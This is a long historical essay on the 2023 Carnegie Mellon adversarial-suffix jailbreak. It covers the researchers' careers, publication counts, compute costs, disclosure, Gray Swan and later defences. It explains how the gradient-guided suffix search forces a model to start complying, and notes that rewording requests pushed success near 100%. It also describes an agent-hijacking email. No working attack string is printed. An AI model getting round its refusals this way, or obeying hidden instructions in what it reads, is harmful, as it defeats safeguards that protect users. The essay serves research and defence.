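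Zou and colleagues proposed testing the Vicuna explanation by building similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and seeing whether the success rate rose. They found that suffixes from LLaMA models trained on Claude's answers had the highest average success across a group of other models. But that average does not show whether transfer to Claude itself improved, so the explanation remains open.

The added text was also less random than it looked. Some of it contained recognizable instructions, and one recurring phrase matched a trick people had already found by hand. In attacks on images, the alterations usually contain nothing a person can interpret. Kolter saw some hope in this difference because there might be fewer working attacks than the number of possible strings suggests, which could make them easier to block.

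### Disclosure and the companies' response

Zou and colleagues say they shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication. Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had heard about the methods earlier in the same week. A few days was too little time to retrain a model, but a longer delay might not have helped much, since nobody knew of a general fix.

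On the project's website, the researchers argued that it was right to publish the work in full. They said the techniques were simple and had appeared in similar forms before, so any determined team could have discovered them. They also argued that another way to get harmful answers did little additional damage because many handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating. They released their code, but Metz reported that they kept some of the suffixes private.

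The researchers were more worried about later systems that would act on their own after reading text from the web. Fredrikson made the same argument in the university's announcement, saying the immediate harm from a chatbot's objectionable answers might not be especially severe. Kolter was not offering a new justification when he emphasized prompt injection that December, because Fredrikson, his co-author, had already been concerned about attackers taking control of autonomous systems.

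OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it was working to make its models more robust. Google said it had built important guardrails into its chatbot, Bard, and would keep improving them. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said the company was researching ways to stop such attacks and that "there is more work to be done". Somesh Jha, a University of Wisconsin professor who also worked at Google, told Metz that the paper was "a game changer" and could force the industry to rethink its guardrails.

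Less seems to have changed in practice. Kolter said in December that he didn't think any company had done more in direct response than block the exact string printed in the press. That does little to stop the attack, because the method can produce any number of other strings.

### Automated attacks in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 success rates come from tests on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now long out of date. Their developers have since released many stronger models with more training against attacks.

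In the 2023 paper, Zou and colleagues claimed to be the first to show that automatically generated jailbreaks transfer reliably across many language models. Kolter's company, Gray Swan, describes the attack as the first automated jailbreak of a large language model and says it set off a "gold rush" of research on attacks and defences. Gray Swan's claim to a first is too broad, because Carlini and colleagues had automatically jailbroken models using images a month earlier, and AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, worked nearly as well on Vicuna when given the right objective.

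Automated attacks have become more capable since then. In early 2025 Rando and colleagues still considered people better than automatic methods at finding the worst inputs. In June 2026 Kolter told Latent Space that Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, had done "quite a bit better" than people in a recent competition. Fredrikson qualified this, saying that Shade had found more weaknesses within a fixed time on a particular set of tasks but was not superhuman.

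Gray Swan used large amounts of data from skilled human attackers to train a family of language models, including Shade, specifically to attack other models. Kolter said ordinary frontier models are very bad at this, mainly because they refuse to do it.

Fredrikson said Gray Swan's automated tests could still make models misbehave when the leading laboratories brought them in. The laboratories had shifted their attention from chatbots that answer forbidden questions to agents that use tools and read untrusted text. Anthropic, for example, had asked Gray Swan to test how well its Mythos model resisted hidden instructions in material it fetched while writing code.

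Some evidence also comes from outside Gray Swan, which sells these tests. Fortune (2025) reported on a study that found nearly every major AI model, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, still vulnerable to a form of jailbreak. Gradient-based attacks also still work on some open-weight models. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that they worked on an undefended Llama 3, which was an old model by then.

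One Gray Swan competition had more encouraging results. Human attackers tried to trick people doing tasks in a web browser or to hijack AI agents doing the same tasks. Skilled attackers fooled the people 60% to 70% of the time. Some agents were very easy to hijack, but attackers found only a handful of successful attacks against a couple of the models, which surprised Fredrikson. He cautioned that this did not make the agents safer than people, because leading models still fell for tricks that no person would, such as an email telling an agent that it is in a simulation and should forward all future messages to a stranger.

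## Computing power, open models and money

To attack chatbots, the researchers needed a model whose internals they could compute with and machines to run the search. Both became available to the Carnegie Mellon groups in 2023, so access to computing power is a plausible cause of the turn. None of the researchers has named it as a motive, and the case for it is inferred from release dates, hardware notes and acknowledgements. These suggest that open-weight chatbots made the attack possible and donated machines made it easier. They offer little evidence that a shortage of computing power led anyone to move away from certificates.

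### Certificates on consumer graphics cards

The hardware reported in the certificate papers was modest. An individual could buy any of the graphics cards in the first four rows below for a desktop computer.

| Paper | Hardware | Running time | Sponsors and donors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wong and Kolter, 2017 | One Titan X | About 5 hours to train on MNIST | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (Young Faculty Award) |
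| Wong and colleagues, 2018 | One GTX 1080 Ti for the MNIST timing | Under a minute per pass through MNIST | None acknowledged |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Four RTX 2080 Ti | About 3 days to train on ImageNet | Bosch Center for AI (grant to Cohen) |
| Leino and colleagues, 2021 | One RTX 3080 | About 1.5 hours to train on CIFAR-10 | DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory; Software Engineering Institute |
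| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Machines from the Center for AI Safety for many experiments | 500 search steps per suffix | DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory; Army Research Office; National Science Foundation |

Computing power limited the first method. To bound a network's outputs, Wong and Kolter had to send a separate signal through the network for every value in the input, plus more for each hidden unit that an attacker might switch on or off. A cropped ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, 192 times as many as the 784 in an MNIST digit, and ImageNet networks are also far larger. Wong and Kolter called the calculation "completely infeasible" for ImageNet.

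Six months later, Wong and colleagues replaced most of those signals with a fixed number of random ones and estimated the total from the median result. On MNIST, ten random signals worked about as well as the exact calculation and used less than 700 megabytes of memory. The largest CIFAR-10 network still took 28 minutes per pass through the training images. In a footnote, they admitted the irony of putting "scaling" in the title of a paper that went no further than CIFAR-10. They found that training for robustness often pushed many of a network's weights to exactly zero, so a faster machine would not have solved the whole problem.

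Computing power was much less of a barrier to training with the next two methods. Training one ImageNet classifier took four cards three days, or 12 card-days. Cohen and colleagues reported results at three noise levels, each with its own classifier, for a total of about 36 card-days. Certification remained slow, and the full ImageNet validation set would have taken one card about 64 days. Predictions without a certificate were much faster. With 100 noisy copies of a picture, each prediction took 0.15 seconds and accuracy was 65%, although the procedure gave no answer for 12% of pictures.

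Lipschitz-bounded networks took even less computation to certify, and they also trained quickly. Leino and colleagues trained for 800 passes through CIFAR-10 at 6.9 seconds each, or about an hour and a half. Convex relaxation needed 60 passes at 517 seconds each, or more than eight and a half hours, on a different card, and it ran out of memory on a harder dataset with 200 classes. When Hu and colleagues took up ImageNet in January 2023, they wrote that Lipschitz certification was already efficient enough for it in principle, and that the obstacle was the strict limits the method places on a network during training.

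Certificates were therefore becoming more affordable for a university laboratory in the years before the attack. If computing costs had driven the researchers away from certified robustness, they would have had more reason to leave in 2018.

### Open models that refuse

Outsiders could send questions to ChatGPT but could not compute its gradients, which the search for adversarial prompts needs. Open-weight language models such as GPT-2 had been available since 2019, but they had not been trained to refuse requests, so there was nothing to jailbreak.

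Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it, and copies soon spread online. In March, a group of academics released Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA. Meta released Llama 2, including a chat version trained to refuse harmful requests, on 18 July. The Carnegie Mellon researchers posted their attack on 27 July, so Llama 2 came too late to have prompted the project, but they still had time to test it. Vicuna mattered most, and it had been available for about four months by then.

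The attack relied heavily on the LLaMA family. To find a suffix that works on several models at once, Zou and colleagues added up the models' gradients, which is straightforward only if the models divide text into the same tokens. They used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, two chatbots derived from LLaMA. They say they chose this combination largely for simplicity and that others would work, but a single release from Meta had given them closely related models that they could attack together.

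A 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 14 gigabytes, more than one of the older cards could hold. The RTX 2080 Ti has 11 gigabytes of memory, and the RTX 3080 of early 2021 had 10. A laboratory could compress the model or split it across several cards, but the four models in the largest search together had 40 billion parameters, which take up 80 gigabytes before any working memory. A cluster of data-centre cards would have made this work easier.

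### What the attack cost to compute

The search starts with a meaningless suffix of 20 tokens. At each step, the program uses the gradient to shortlist 256 replacements for each token, which makes 5,120 possible single changes. It picks 512 of these at random, runs the model on each to see how likely the model is to begin its reply by complying, and keeps the best. After 500 steps, it has run the model 500 × 512 = 256,000 times.

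Access to a model's parameters let Zou and colleagues use its gradient, which greatly reduced the computing they needed. LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so checking every possible replacement would take 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 runs per step instead of 512, or 1,250 times as many. They found that exhaustive searches of this kind can work well but are impractical in most settings.

Running a language model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Assume that the chat template, request, suffix and target opening together come to about 100 tokens. One run of a 7-billion-parameter model then takes

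2 × 7 billion × 100 = 1.4 × 10¹² operations,

and a full search for one request takes 256,000 times that, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁷. A suffix meant to work on 25 requests costs up to 25 times as much, about 9 × 10¹⁸. This is an upper estimate, because the program adds the requests one at a time.

An RTX 2080 Ti can perform at most about 13 trillion operations per second at standard precision, so four of them running for three days could do no more than 4 × 259,200 × 13 trillion = 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Pretraining, the initial training of a language model on a huge body of text, takes about six operations per parameter per token. Meta trained the smallest LLaMA, which has 7 billion parameters, on about a trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 6 × 7 billion × 1 trillion = 4.2 × 10²² operations.

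| Task | Estimated operations |
| --- | --- |
| Suffix for one request, 7-billion-parameter model | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Suffix for 25 requests, same model | Up to 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Training one certified ImageNet classifier, 2019 | Up to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| The three suffixes behind the transfer results | Up to 1 × 10²⁰ |
| Pretraining the smallest LLaMA | 4 × 10²² |

Attacking an open chatbot thus took about as much computation as training a certified ImageNet classifier had in 2019. Pretraining the chatbot's underlying model took nearly 5,000 times as much. On a single data-centre card sustaining 10¹⁴ operations per second, the attack would take about a day and the pretraining 13 years.

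The published experiments took more computation than the transfer suffixes alone. The researchers also ran separate searches for 100 strings and 100 behaviours on each of two models, and repeated them with AutoPrompt, the strongest earlier method. Together, these searches total roughly 4 × 10²⁰ operations, which would take about seven weeks on one such card or six days on eight. At an assumed rent of $3 per card-hour, they would cost about $3,500. Failed attempts and development work probably multiplied that figure, but a funded research group could afford even ten times as much.

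The new search did far better than AutoPrompt on Llama 2 even though both ran the models the same number of times, so more computing does not explain the attack's success. AutoPrompt considers replacements at only one position in each step, while the new search considers all positions. Longer searches could also make the attack less effective. In the run with four models, success against other companies' chatbots rose during the first half of the 500 steps and then began to fall, apparently because the suffix was becoming too specialized to the models used in the search.

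Testing the commercial models required no special hardware and only a few queries for each request. When the suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request, for example by asking for a tutorial instead of instructions. This raised the success rate to nearly 100%.

Defending a chatbot by the standard method, adversarial training, would have taken far more computation because it requires new attacks throughout training. For a separate suffix for each of 10,000 training examples, the searches alone would take 3.6 × 10²¹ operations, or more than a year on the same card. Zou and colleagues call such training the most natural next question and leave it for future work. They do not mention how much computation it would take, but the amount gives a university group a practical reason to publish an attack before attempting a defence.

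### Donated machines and older grants

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, was running a computing cluster that outside safety researchers could apply to use. Zou and colleagues thank the center for "generously providing computational resources" for many of their experiments, but do not thank it for money. Zou and Wang were also affiliated with the center, so it may have been acting more like an employer equipping its staff than a charity drawing in outsiders.

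This is the best documentary evidence that computing power affected the project. It shows that the researchers used donated machines, but not that they would have dropped the idea without them. The word "many" also implies that some experiments ran elsewhere. The center's involvement did not mean giving up certificates, since Mangal and colleagues listed Wang at the center when they published their defence of certification that October.

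The three government awards that supported the attack all date from before the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that new funding did not prompt the change of subject. DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory supported the work under agreement FA8750-15-2-0277, which Leino and colleagues had also acknowledged for their certificates in 2021. The "15" in a defence agreement number is the fiscal year of the award, so this one dates from 2015. By the same convention, the Army grant dates from 2021. The National Science Foundation numbers its awards by the year of the proposal, which was 2019 for this one.

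Acknowledgements do not show how much each sponsor paid or which researcher's time it covered, but the research evidently did not need new sponsors to change direction. Broad, long-running grants can let a professor take up a new problem without first persuading anyone to fund it. The Bosch Center for AI, an industrial sponsor, had paid for Cohen's work on smoothing, and Kolter still listed it as an affiliation on the attack paper.

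Funding specifically for work on attacks came later. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization co-founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, supports Kolter through its programme on trustworthy AI. According to press coverage in Carnegie Mellon University's profile of Kolter, Schmidt's spending on basic AI safety research is $10 million, and Kolter's part concerns attacks. The $10 million covers the whole programme. This funding came after the 2023 paper, so it cannot have caused it, but it gives Kolter a reason to keep working on attacks.

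According to Schmidt Sciences, Kolter will also use the award to train a collection of language models to find out why attacks transfer between them. In 2023 he suspected that shared training data was responsible, but he could not settle the question with other people's models because nobody outside the companies controlled what those models were trained on. Testing the idea does not require models on a commercial scale. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text would take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or two weeks on one data-centre GPU. By 2026, Fredrikson's group was training certified image networks of one to two billion parameters. Both groups could by then build fairly large models, though these were still tiny by the standards of the leading companies.

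### Pushed out or drawn in?

Scarce computing power can help explain why these researchers attacked language models rather than building them. A laboratory that followed the advice of Zou and colleagues to look for "wholesale alternatives" to repairing a finished model would have had to pretrain one, at several thousand times the cost of an attack. But scarce computing power does not explain why the researchers left image classifiers, where their own recent methods ran on equipment they already had.

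Kolter had also begun to use other people's large models before he turned to chatbots. The smoothing record of June 2022 relied on two ready-made models, and the attack a year later used Vicuna in the same way. A university group could get striking results in both proofs and attacks with models that somebody else had paid to train.

The other reading, that open weights and donated machines drew the researchers in, fits the dates better. The attack appeared four months after Vicuna, and the method needed a model of that kind. But the dates also fit general excitement about chatbots as the cause, because ChatGPT had come out only three months before LLaMA. A researcher who wanted to study chatbots for any reason would have started at about the same time and with the same models.

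The other team working on the problem provides a partial test of whether computing power and open models were enough. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr were at Google DeepMind, which has vastly more computing power than a university department, and they had the same access to Vicuna as anyone else. Yet the text attacks they tried on it in June 2023 mostly failed. Open weights let both teams try, but the Google team lacked a better search method.

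## Who moved, who stayed and what they published

Eric Wong left Carnegie Mellon in 2020, and Jeremy Cohen had changed subjects by March 2021. They were first authors on Kolter's best-known certificate papers, yet Kolter kept publishing five or six papers on certificates a year until the end of 2022. Departures therefore explain little of the turn to chatbots, and arrivals explain more, especially that of Andy Zou, a doctoral student co-advised by Kolter and Fredrikson. But career records only show when people moved and what they published next, so any motive inferred from them is a guess.

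### Ten careers

| Person | Certificate work | Move | First attack on, or defence of, language models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zico Kolter | Convex relaxation, randomized smoothing | Stayed; became head of the Machine Learning Department in 2024 | March 2023 (defence for text models), then the July 2023 attack |
| Matt Fredrikson | Lipschitz-bounded networks | Stayed; also runs Gray Swan | July 2023 attack |
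| Eric Wong | Convex relaxation | To MIT in 2020 and the University of Pennsylvania in 2022 | 2023 (attack on "black box" models) |
| Huan Zhang | Formal verification | At Carnegie Mellon from January 2021 to July 2023, then the University of Illinois | – |
| Jeremy Cohen | Randomized smoothing | Changed subject by March 2021, to how networks train | – |
| Klas Leino | Lipschitz-bounded networks | Unclear; still publishing on certificates in October 2023 | – |
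| Zifan Wang | Lipschitz-bounded networks | To the Center for AI Safety by July 2023 | July 2023 attack |
| Andy Zou | ImageNet certificate, January 2023 | Came from Berkeley as a doctoral student, by 2023 | July 2023 attack |
| Kai Hu | ImageNet certificate, January 2023; LipNeXt, 2026 | Still publishing with Fredrikson in 2026 | 2026 at the latest |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Semidefinite relaxations, 2018, at Stanford | Joined the faculty around 2022 | – |

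A dash means only that no such paper turned up. Cohen's entry, for example, is based on the page *J. Zico Kolter* in dblp, a public database of computer-science papers. That page would not list anything Cohen wrote without Kolter.

The dates for Wong and Zhang are firm because they come from Wong's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Huan Zhang*. The other dates are less exact. Carnegie Mellon University called Wang an alumnus in July 2023 without saying when he had left. *Andy Zou*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists Zou's earlier degrees but not when he arrived. ICLR's *Aditi Raghunathan* lists a 2021 doctorate from Stanford and then a research post at Berkeley. She was writing papers with Kolter by June 2022.

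### Paper counts, 2018 to 2025

The next table counts each paper once per researcher, in the year it first appears on that researcher's list, as a preprint or in print. A paper two of them wrote together counts for both.

"Certificates" covers papers that prove, or help to prove, that a network withstands altered inputs or training data. "Other robustness" covers work without proofs on attacking and defending models that don't process language. "Language models" covers attacks, defences and safety tests for language models, including those that also accept images. Most papers can be sorted by title, but several could go in more than one group, so a difference of one or two papers means little.

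| Researcher | Subject | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kolter | Certificates | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Kolter | Other robustness | 0 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Kolter | Language models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Fredrikson | Certificates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
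| Fredrikson | Other robustness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fredrikson | Language models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Wong | Certificates | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Wong | Other robustness | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Wong | Language models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Kolter's figures come from dblp. His own list, which stops at 2022, contains the same conference papers on robustness, apart from one about a sensor for truck engines. Fredrikson's figures come from *Matt Fredrikson*, a bibliography that runs to September 2025. Wong's list ends in May 2025 and mostly gives the year of formal publication, so some of his papers appear later in the table than they would under Kolter's name. Two formally published in 2025 had been public since 2023, and the table counts them there. Wong and Kolter's first certificate paper was posted in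 November 2017, so it is missing from Kolter's row.

Kolter and Fredrikson had both published attacks on models before they turned to aligned language models in 2023. In 2019 Kolter published one certificate paper and seven other papers on robustness, six of them on attacks. One of the attacks put stickers on a camera lens, and another used music to interfere with the software that listens for a voice assistant's name. By 2016, before he published any certificates, Fredrikson had co-written *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, a well-known attack on image classifiers. Both men had also worked on detecting malicious software early in their careers.

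Kolter joked in December 2023 that he had thought he was out of adversarial attacks. His publication counts partly support this. His robustness papers on topics other than certificates fell from seven in 2019 to two in 2022. His certificate papers fell later and more suddenly, from five in 2022 to one in 2023. Fredrikson published four papers on certificates in 2023, more than in any other year, and two on attacking or defending language models. Kolter might have given up on proofs and then looked for something else, but Fredrikson's record doesn't fit that account.

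Kolter's interest in language models also went well beyond security. From 2018 to 2022, only one of his paper titles mentioned them. For the four months before he posted the attack, dblp lists a method for making text models more robust, a method for shrinking large language models, and a study of using them as simple classifiers. From 2023 to 2025, about 17 of his other papers mentioned language models in their titles but were not about attacks or defences. He would have had little reason to write most of these if he had only been looking for a new security problem. They suggest that much of his group became interested in language models, and that the attack was one result of that interest.

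### Wong at Pennsylvania

Wong's career is the best test of whether the turn depended on conditions at Carnegie Mellon, because he made the same turn elsewhere. He finished his doctorate under Kolter in 2020. While a student, he worked at Bosch, where he built a neural network to estimate the amount of fuel injected into a truck engine. He also proved a limit on the network's worst error under sensor noise. This was one of the few times any of these researchers brought a guarantee close to an industrial product.

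Wong then spent two years at MIT, where he helped develop a certificate against patch attacks, which can change one region of an image by any amount. He joined the University of Pennsylvania in 2022. In May 2023 he gave a keynote called "Adversarial Prompting: Return of the Adversarial Example" at a workshop of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. By then he and three Pennsylvania colleagues had written an attack on what they called black-box foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models whose internals the attacker cannot see. Kolter and Fredrikson published their attack about two months later.

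Later that year his group produced SmoothLLM, the defence that takes a vote over a model's responses to altered copies of a prompt, and PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes and revises jailbreaks against another. PAIR works from the target's replies, usually fewer than twenty, without access to its parameters. In 2024 the group helped release JailbreakBench, a standard set of tests for attacks and defences.

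Companies took up this work quickly. Wong reports that Meta used PAIR while developing Llama 3, that Anthropic used it in a study of deceptive models, and that Google tested Gemini 1.5 with JailbreakBench. All of this happened within about a year. Almost no one had used certificates for images in six years, so a researcher who wanted people to use his work had a practical reason to stay with language models. It is unclear from Wong's record whether this mattered to him.

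Grants cannot have started his turn to attacking language models either, since the first award on his list that is clearly for language-model security came from Amazon in 2024. It was worth $70,000 plus $50,000 of computing. He still does some work on proofs. In 2025 the National Science Foundation gave him $675,000 for a five-year project on certified explanations, which aims to guarantee that explanations of a model's decisions can be trusted.

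Wong turned to language models within months of Kolter, his former adviser, although he had left Carnegie Mellon three years earlier and was working with new colleagues. This suggests a cause outside Carnegie Mellon, and the spread of chatbots is the most obvious candidate. The timing is not conclusive, because the two had the same training, went to the same conferences and could easily have influenced each other.

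### Zhang and formal verification

Huan Zhang had the same opportunity to move to attacking language models but continued to work on certified robustness. He joined Carnegie Mellon as a postdoctoral researcher in January 2021 and co-wrote six of Kolter's 13 certificate papers from 2021 onwards. He specialises in verification, which means trying to prove that an already trained network behaves correctly within a perturbation budget.

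Much of this work uses a method called branch and bound. The triangles that convex relaxation draws around ReLU units allow outputs the units could never produce. If a unit's input can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the triangle allows an output of up to 0.5 when the input is 0, although the true output is 0. Branch and bound splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit's input is negative and one where it is positive. The unit follows a straight line in each case, so it no longer needs the triangle. If the program can certify both cases, it has certified the original problem. If not, it splits another unit. The number of cases can double with every split, so most of the research is about getting tighter bounds from fewer splits.

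Zhang and Kolter's *Beta-CROWN* (March 2021) made the bounds for these split cases quicker to compute. A 2022 paper added constraints, called cutting planes, that rule out impossible combinations of unit outputs. In May 2024, nine months after Zhang became an assistant professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, the two posted an extension to networks whose units respond along a curve instead of a line with a single bend. The university still lists formal verification among his interests and says he led a team that won the field's international competition. A bibliography of his papers also lists 2024 work on neural controllers with a proof of stability.

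Zhang's last month at Carnegie Mellon was July 2023, the month the attack appeared, so his departure came too late to have caused either the attack or the drop in Kolter's certificate papers. Kolter posted only one such paper in 2023, in February, five months before Zhang left. But Zhang co-authored both certificate papers that Kolter has posted since the start of 2023. By then, this part of Kolter's research seems to have depended on Zhang, and losing him may have made it harder to revive.

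Cohen moved from certificates to studying how networks train, which shows that someone could leave certificates for a reason other than chatbots. In March 2021, two years after the smoothing paper, he and Kolter posted a study of gradient descent, the standard procedure for training networks. They found that training tends to settle at the point where its steps are almost too large to be stable. Cohen was still working on training with Kolter in 2024. The group continued its smoothing research without him, and Kolter co-wrote the record ImageNet result in 2022.

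The department still had people who understood certificates. Raghunathan, who arrived around 2022, had developed the Stanford method that competed with Wong and Kolter's. Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan* describes her as interested in robust systems "with guarantees". But judging by their titles, none of the papers she wrote with Kolter up to 2025 is about certificates or attacks. Most are about training data and how models perform on unfamiliar data.

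### The authors of both papers

Hu, Zou, Wang, Leino and Fredrikson posted their ImageNet certificate in January 2023. Six months later, three of the five co-wrote the attack on chatbots. Kolter and Nicholas Carlini had co-written the paper that set the smoothing record in June 2022. Of the six authors on the attack paper's final version, all except Milad Nasr had worked on one of these two certificates in the 13 months before the attack.

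The same people worked on certification and on attacking language models, some of them at the same time, so it seems unlikely that one group replaced another. Fredrikson and Wang co-wrote their defence of certification in October 2023, after the attack, and Fredrikson and Hu were still improving image certificates in 2026.

Zou was the most important newcomer. He had studied at Berkeley under Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt, and Steinhardt had co-authored work on robustness certificates with Raghunathan in 2018. AI Frontiers' *Andy Zou* lists both Kolter and Fredrikson as his advisers at Carnegie Mellon. The two professors had worked on robustness in neighbouring groups for years, but dblp has no joint paper by them before the attack of July 2023. It lists eight up to the end of 2025, all co-authored by Zou.

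Research groups often start working together through a shared student, so Zou's arrival may help explain why this attack came from both groups. The professors may also have decided to collaborate first and then taken on a student to do the work. Zou alone can't explain the interest in language models, because Kolter's group was already publishing papers on them without him.

Wang's move to the Center for AI Safety probably helped the project too, because he kept publishing with Fredrikson and the center lent the project computers.

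Newcomers became even more important after 2023. Alexander Robey, the first author of SmoothLLM, finished his doctorate at Pennsylvania in August 2024 and then joined Kolter as a postdoctoral researcher, according to his *Short Bio*. Zou, Robey or both worked on six of Kolter's seven papers on language-model security in 2025. By then, people were coming to Carnegie Mellon partly because of the turn to attacking language models.

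Kai Hu moved from certificates into attacks. He led the 2023 work on ImageNet, and in 2026 he and Fredrikson published *Jailbreak-Zero* with seven others. *Jailbreak-Zero* presents an automated way to attack language models that measures success against a written policy instead of a fixed list of harmful examples (Hu, Aggarwal et al., 2026). Hu also worked on the LipNeXt certificates that year.

### Gray Swan and the return to defence

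Kolter, Fredrikson and Zou founded a company, Gray Swan, based on the research. The name refers to an unlikely but foreseeable event. Fredrikson is chief executive, Zou is chief technology officer, and Kolter is chief technical adviser. Kolter also keeps his university post and sits on OpenAI's board. The three probably started the company in 2024 or shortly before, since Zou and colleagues did not list it as an affiliation in the December 2023 revision of their paper, and Kolter was describing its products by early 2025.

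The company pays outsiders to break models. On Latent Space, Fredrikson said that AI laboratories sponsor many of its prize competitions and that its online community has about 15,000 members. By June 2026 it had raised a first large round of investment from backers including the data company Snowflake. The company almost certainly started too late to be the reason its founders began working on attacks.

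In July 2023 Fredrikson told the university that learning to mount an attack is often the first step towards a strong defence. He, Kolter and Zou posted a defence in June 2024, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Circuit breakers are meant to stop a model once it has begun to comply, the moment their 2023 attack exploited. Training pushes the model's internal state on harmful answers away from that of the original model, and keeps its state on ordinary text almost unchanged. A model trained this way should become incoherent when it starts a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. Ordinary refusal training works on the request instead, so a new kind of prompt can get around it.

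*Safety Pretraining* (April 2025), which Kolter and Zou wrote with Robey and six others, changes the text a model first learns from, for example by filtering or rewriting harmful material, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on later corrections. Zou and colleagues had called for something close to this in 2023, when they asked for alternatives to repairing a finished model.

Both defences are empirical and come with no proof that a determined attacker will fail, so Kolter had returned to defence but not to certificates. His group also kept studying the attack. In October 2025 he, Robey and others published a paper on why adversarial suffixes transfer between models, which he had been unable to explain in 2023.
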